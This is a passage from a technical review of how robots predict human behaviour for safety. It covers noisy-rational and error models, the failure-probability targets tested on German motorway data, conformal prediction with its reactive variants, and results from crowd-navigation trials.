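The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argues that, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to work out even roughly what the person wants. A more accurate model of behaviour does not help, because a perfect one would only reproduce what the person does, mistakes included. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because a machine has to know which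 of the person's actions to treat as mistakes in order to do better than the person.

This matters much less to a robot that only has to keep out of the way. All four explanations of the commuter predict route A tomorrow, so the robot can avoid them without knowing why they take it. A navigation app designed to help the commuter has to choose between the explanations, because sending the person along route B would save the first commuter two minutes a day but spoil the second one's walk.

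A predictor does need the right explanation when circumstances change. If roadworks close route A, the commuter in a hurry will probably switch to B, while the one who wants a long walk may try C. But the robot can plan for both routes and correct its prediction once it sees which one the person takes. A helper that has mistaken a preference for a bias can't correct the mistake by watching, because the person's behaviour fits both explanations.

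In shared control, a robot helping a person has to distinguish their mistakes from their intentions. If someone keeps steering a robot arm to the left of a cup, they may be misjudging the controls or trying to reach a spoon beside the cup. The assistance in Lunar Lander could make this distinction because everyone was trying to land between the flags.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. It cannot learn these from observation alone. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The noisy-rational model includes a simple one, that people usually do what serves their aims and that their errors favour no particular direction. Christiano considers simple error models good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from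 one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

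## How accurate are the intervals when tested on real behaviour?

95% uncertainty intervals are well calibrated if, over many cases, they contain the true action or position 95% of the time. Most of the trials so far counted collisions or measured distances, which provide little evidence about calibration, and they were too small to check a low failure probability. Cheng and colleagues tested calibration directly on recorded motorway traffic and found that common ways of modelling drivers become unreliable well before reaching the low failure probabilities a car would need.

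### How small does the failure probability have to be?

Suppose a robot car plans ten seconds ahead, and each plan is safe with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001, the guarantee allows one violation in every 1,000 plans, or about one every three hours. The lowest δ that Cheng and colleagues found in work with noisy-rational models was 0.01, which was the limit in the quadcopter trials. At that level, a car could have a violation every 17 minutes.

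Cheng and colleagues estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷, or less than one violation in three years of non-stop driving. They conclude that a robot car needs a δ of about 10⁻⁸ or lower, which is a million times stricter than 0.01.

The arithmetic gives the worst rate that the guarantee allows. A car on an empty road will do much better, and a driver who leaves the predicted interval doesn't necessarily hit anything. A higher δ could also be acceptable for a slow, light robot than for a car. But in traffic, these differences are unlikely to close a millionfold gap.

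Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. If two sensors each miss a car once in 10,000 times, and their errors are independent, both miss it only once in 100 million times. Cheng and colleagues accept this argument for sensors but not for predictions of people, because different predictors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Any predictor that has learned from ordinary driving would fail to predict a sudden swerve.

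### A test on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, and cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. The models had to predict the last eight seconds of each piece from the first two seconds and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars.

The test was easier than real driving in several ways. The models were trained only on situations that closely matched those in the test, with cars that had stayed within two feet of the same path for the first two seconds. The models were also given the lane each driver was heading for. A prediction had to hold for only two seconds, because a real planner would have made a new one by then.

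The Gaussian model was reasonably accurate only when δ was about 0.01 or higher. Below that, the share of drivers who left the predicted bounds differed greatly from δ. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better at low δ. Cheng and colleagues report that, across the models they tested, errors in the probability of rare events often reached several orders of magnitude.

A Gaussian fits ordinary driving well because most drivers make small corrections within their lane. But under a Gaussian, large deviations are extremely rare, with only about one case in 1.7 million falling more than five standard deviations from the average. Real drivers occasionally swerve into the next lane, and how often they do so can't be estimated from their small corrections.

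Widening the bounds is not an easy solution either, because at five standard deviations they already reached into the neighbouring lanes. A robot that stayed outside them could hardly drive alongside another car.

In an experiment with artificial data, the shape of the distribution mattered more than the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points and tested it on 10 million more. The fitted Gaussian predicted rare violations accurately when the data were Gaussian. When the researchers added one type of uneven noise, violations at low δ were about ten times as common as predicted, and more training data didn't help.

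### Does the result apply to noisy-rational models?

Cheng and colleagues did not fit a separate noisy-rational model. They argue that on a motorway the model reduces to a Gaussian and so must have the same errors as one. This is true if the action value falls with the square of the deviation from the best action and β is fixed.

The shape of the distribution depends on the action value. If the value falls in proportion to the deviation rather than to its square, the probability of an action more than five standard deviations away is 0.08%, about 1,500 times the Gaussian figure. The test is therefore evidence against only one choice of reward, and another might fit drivers better.

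Uncertainty about β also makes large deviations more likely. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to β values of 10, 1 and 0.05, each with its own Gaussian. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 1.88, and the probability of a deviation more than five times that size is 0.1%. For a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation, it would be 0.00006%.

The motorway test partly covers this case, because it used mixtures of three Gaussians, and averaging over three values of β also produces such a mixture. But Cheng and colleagues did not test a robot that keeps updating β. Such a robot would widen its interval as soon as a driver began to drift.

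Updating β would help less with the first moment of a swerve. Before the driver does anything unusual, the predicted probability of a large deviation depends almost entirely on the probability the robot still assigns to a low β. In the example, reducing the latter from one third to one in a thousand cuts the probability of the same deviation from 0.1% to 0.0003%. The designer's choices of prior and of how quickly old evidence fades both affect this result. To make the prediction accurate at 10⁻⁸, the designer would have to know how often drivers suddenly become unpredictable, which is the rare event the model was supposed to predict.

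Inferring goals has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues modelled two types of behaviour as Gaussians and tried to tell them apart with an error probability of 10⁻⁸. When the data for each type were uniformly distributed instead, no observation was clear enough to decide between them.

The test is therefore strong evidence against Gaussian bounds at low δ, and a good reason to doubt noisy-rational bounds until someone tests them. The results are more encouraging at the 1% level, which noisy-rational planners have used. The Gaussian was roughly right there, but only for predictions two seconds ahead and with the driver's target lane known.

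### Would more data help?

A robot could avoid assuming any shape by learning the bounds directly from data. Quantile regression, for example, estimates a region that contains a share 1 − δ of the recorded trajectories. In the motorway test, it was much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but it quickly became unreliable at lower values because few recorded trajectories lay outside the region.

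Cheng and colleagues found that the lowest reliable δ was roughly inversely proportional to the number of trajectories, so a δ ten times smaller needs about ten times as much data. If this trend continues, a δ of 10⁻⁸ would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

The extension goes far beyond the range they could check, but learning theory supports it. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

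(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + d/δ

where d measures how flexible the model is. Scenario optimisation, which draws a boundary around the recorded trajectories and computes how often a new one should cross it, reached a δ of only about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 trajectories.

Cheng and colleagues treat this as a limit on every method. The limit is less strict for a model whose shape is correct. For example, 10,000 points were enough to predict rare events in their artificial data when the data were Gaussian. But verifying that the shape is correct for rare events would still require observing a great many of them.

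They suggest solving this by combining learned predictions with rules about how people interact. An "assume-guarantee contract" sets out what each driver must do as long as the others meet their own obligations. For example, it could forbid a driver to pretend to let someone merge and then speed up to hit them. The robot would use learned patterns to predict what people normally do, and the contract to rule out certain dangerous actions altogether.

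Cheng and colleagues describe relying on a contract as trading one challenge for another. A contract avoids the need to estimate the probability of each rare trajectory, but the robot's safety then depends on other drivers complying with it. If one driver in a million breaks the contract, it can't guarantee a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to calibrate an interval. It measures how wrong a predictor has been on recorded cases and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those errors. The predictor can be a noisy-rational model, a neural network or a straight line, and it doesn't have to be correct.

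Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic procedure for a robot's plan:

1. Record N walks that the predictor did not train on.
2. For each walk, find the largest distance between the predicted and the true position at any moment.
3. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in place k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
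5. Keep the robot at least that far, plus the usual safety distance, from every predicted position.

Suppose a robot has 19 recorded walks, and the three largest errors are 52, 61 and 140 centimetres. For δ = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is 61 centimetres. For δ = 0.05, k is 19 and the radius is 140 centimetres.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works. If the new walk is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 18th smallest recorded error only if it ranks 19th or 20th, a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Because each error is the largest over a whole walk, the guarantee covers the entire path.

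When there is too little data, the procedure gives an infinite radius (Binny and Dixit, 2025, *Who Moved My Distribution?*). For δ = 0.01, for example, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors. That δ needs at least 99 recorded walks, and a δ of 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million. Even then, the radius would equal the largest error recorded, which might come from someone who suddenly turned and ran. At 10⁻⁸, conformal prediction would give a valid interval, but probably one too wide to plan around.

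The guarantee holds only on average, over both situations and the possible sets of recorded walks. With 19 walks and δ = 0.1, one set in ten would give an interval that contains the person less than about 81% of the time. With 1,000 walks, the 81% rises to about 89%.

A robot can use the same procedure to correct a noisy-rational model. For each recorded step, it sorts the headings from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it has included the heading the person took. With 99 steps and δ = 0.05, it takes the 95th smallest of these totals. If that total is 99%, the robot has to add headings to its set until their probabilities reach 99% instead of 95%. In the earlier example with β = 1, the set would grow from seven headings to all eight. This corrects the average coverage, but the sets will be large if the model ranks the headings badly.

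### What if people react to the robot?

The guarantee requires the new case and the recorded cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if people react to the robot, because a new radius changes how the robot drives and therefore how people respond. The errors recorded under the old radius are then no longer representative.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moved away from a car, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian would keep walking in the same direction. The target coverage was 90%, but an interval with a radius based on walks without the car almost never contained the pedestrian's path. Recalibrating after each batch of runs also failed at first, because each new radius changed the car's plan. Coverage recovered only once the radius had stopped changing.

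The pedestrian left the interval by moving away from the car, so the low coverage does not mean the car would have hit them. The same error could be dangerous with someone who speeds up to cross first.

Their repair adds an allowance for the reaction before the robot changes its plan:

next radius = q + L × (change in the robot's plan)

Here q is the radius from the latest errors, and L limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the plan. The next plan depends on the next radius, so the robot has to solve for both together. If the current radius r is larger than q, one solution is

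next radius = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

where κ describes how strongly a change in radius feeds back through the robot's plan and people's reactions to it. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, κ was 0.6, r was 8 metres and q was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. It later settled near 1 metre. In the car simulation, the repaired method kept its coverage at the target throughout.

The method needs a starting radius that is already safe, and each update in the car simulation used 1,000 runs. It also needs values for L and κ, which describe how strongly people react. Conformal prediction therefore now requires some model of people, but a limit on their reactions is a much weaker assumption than a full model of their aims.

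Binny and Dixit instead repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. They prove that this happens if other agents' reactions are mild enough. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

### Adding a model of how people avoid each other

Huang and colleagues use an explicit model of people to generate calibration data. The robot first makes a plan using only the predicted paths. It then simulates how people would move if it carried out that plan, measures the prediction errors in the simulation, and plans again with the new radius. The simulated people follow ORCA, a standard rule under which everyone adjusts their velocity to avoid a collision.

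In 100 simulated crossings with ten people, the intervals contained a person's position at all five predicted moments 93% of the time. When the intervals were calibrated on people walking without a robot, the figure was 85%. Both were above the 75% that the theory guaranteed. But the robot was no more successful with the better intervals, reaching its goal without a collision in 98% of runs, compared with 99% for the other method.

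The simulated people in the test followed ORCA, which the robot also used to model them, so its model was nearly perfect. Huang and colleagues expect that real people would differ more from the simulation. The approach would also work with a noisy-rational model of people in place of ORCA, and its accuracy would then depend on how well that model describes people's reactions.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a robot's predictions of what a person wants. A neural network scores each possible intention, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The formula has the same exponential form as the noisy-rational one, with the scores in place of action values. Recorded interactions then determine how likely an intention must be for the robot to consider it. The recordings can also set the formula's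 temperature, which plays the role of 1/β.

The robot acts if all the remaining intentions call for the same action, and otherwise asks the person. Across several tasks, this reduced the help the robot needed by 5–30% compared with other methods. The approach suits a robot that sorts objects into bins with someone, but a robot in a busy corridor can't stop to ask each passer-by where they are going.

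### Recent trials in crowds

Another way to deal with changing behaviour is to adjust the interval continually. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, widen the radius whenever a person turns out to have been outside it and narrow it slightly whenever they were inside:

new radius = old radius + η(m − δ)

Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 10 centimetres and δ = 0.1, a miss adds 9 centimetres and a hit removes 1. The radius therefore stays the same on average if one prediction in ten is a miss.

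This method does not assume that new cases resemble old ones, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average. Huang and colleagues object that a robot may not have time for a long warm-up. The intervals must also sometimes fail to contain what people actually do for the method to find the right width, so it is poorly suited to reaching a very small δ.

Yao and colleagues trained a robot to stay out of these adjustable regions. In simulated crowds like those it trained on, it reached its goal in 96.9% of runs and collided in 2.9%. A similar robot that did not use the uncertainty estimates collided in 7.3%. They also ran the system on a real wheeled robot and reported that it navigated safely through sparse and dense crowds.

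Gonzales and colleagues calibrate a safety margin instead of a region around each person. The robot computes a safety value for each action, based on its distance from people and how that distance is changing. The margin allows for errors in this value, and a method called conformal risk control keeps the average error beyond the margin below a chosen limit. Limiting the average is a weaker guarantee than limiting the probability of failure, because an average excess of 0.01 still allows an excess of 0.1 in one case out of ten.

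In their simulated crowds, people followed a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. The table shows averages over 500 runs for each method.

| Safety margin | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

A fixed margin has to cover the most uncertain situations, so the robot was too cautious everywhere else. In head-on meetings with one person, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot reached its goal only 14% of the time. With an adaptive margin, it reached its goal 78% of the time and collided in 2% of runs. The formal guarantee covers only one time step. In crowds, the robot with the adaptive margin had a safety-violation rate of 53%.

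Large calibrated intervals can also cause the freezing robot problem, by stopping a planner from working at all. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares a new system with an earlier planner that had to stay outside every conformal region, even though these regions sometimes grew without limit. When eight people walked towards the robot, the earlier planner took 102 seconds on average and most of its runs timed out, while the new system took 39 seconds.

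Guo and colleagues let the planner enter the regions at a penalty, then check the finished plan against them. If the plan fails, the robot tries a list of simple alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of them passes, it brakes anyway and records that it could not certify any action. Guo and colleagues count those moments as possible violations, so their guarantee is weaker in crowds where the robot has the fewest options.

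Guo and colleagues' system reached its goal in 83 of 90 simulated runs with 4 to 12 people, and 2 runs involved a collision. These figures are rough because each setting had only ten runs. For one setting, the collision rate was 10% in the main comparison and 20% in another test. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no collision figures for it.

The best of these systems still collide in about 2–3% of simulated crossings. The simulations are often deliberately crowded, and the simulated people may be worse than real ones at avoiding a robot, so the rate among real people could be lower. But no trial comes close to showing a failure probability as low as 10⁻³, let alone 10⁻⁸.

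### Sets of behaviours without probabilities

If nobody can measure such small probabilities, a robot could plan without them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this as part of a wider plan for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a model of the world that people can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to inspect and highly accurate. They suggest that the model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to them. A system would count as safe only if it met its safety requirement for every behaviour in the set.

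Such a set does not require a value of β, a list of goals or a correct distribution, but the robot has to guard against unlikely behaviours as much as likely ones. If the set contains everything a person could physically do, the robot must again avoid the full forward reachable set.

Guarding against a smaller set of positions gives the robot more space but requires an assumption about how people will move. A person moving at up to 1 metre per second can reach any point in a circle of 28 square metres within three seconds. If the robot guards only against headings within 45 degrees of the person's goal, the area shrinks to a quarter, 7 square metres. The robot is then safe around everyone who keeps to those headings, but not around someone who turns back.

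The methods of Bansal and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues are compromises of this kind, because they use a noisy-rational model only to choose the set. Cheng and colleagues suggest contracts, which would define the set by rules of conduct instead.

The designer no longer has to estimate how likely each behaviour is, but still needs evidence that people almost never act outside the set. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe under the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a ten-second plan with 100 steps, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ requires an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰.
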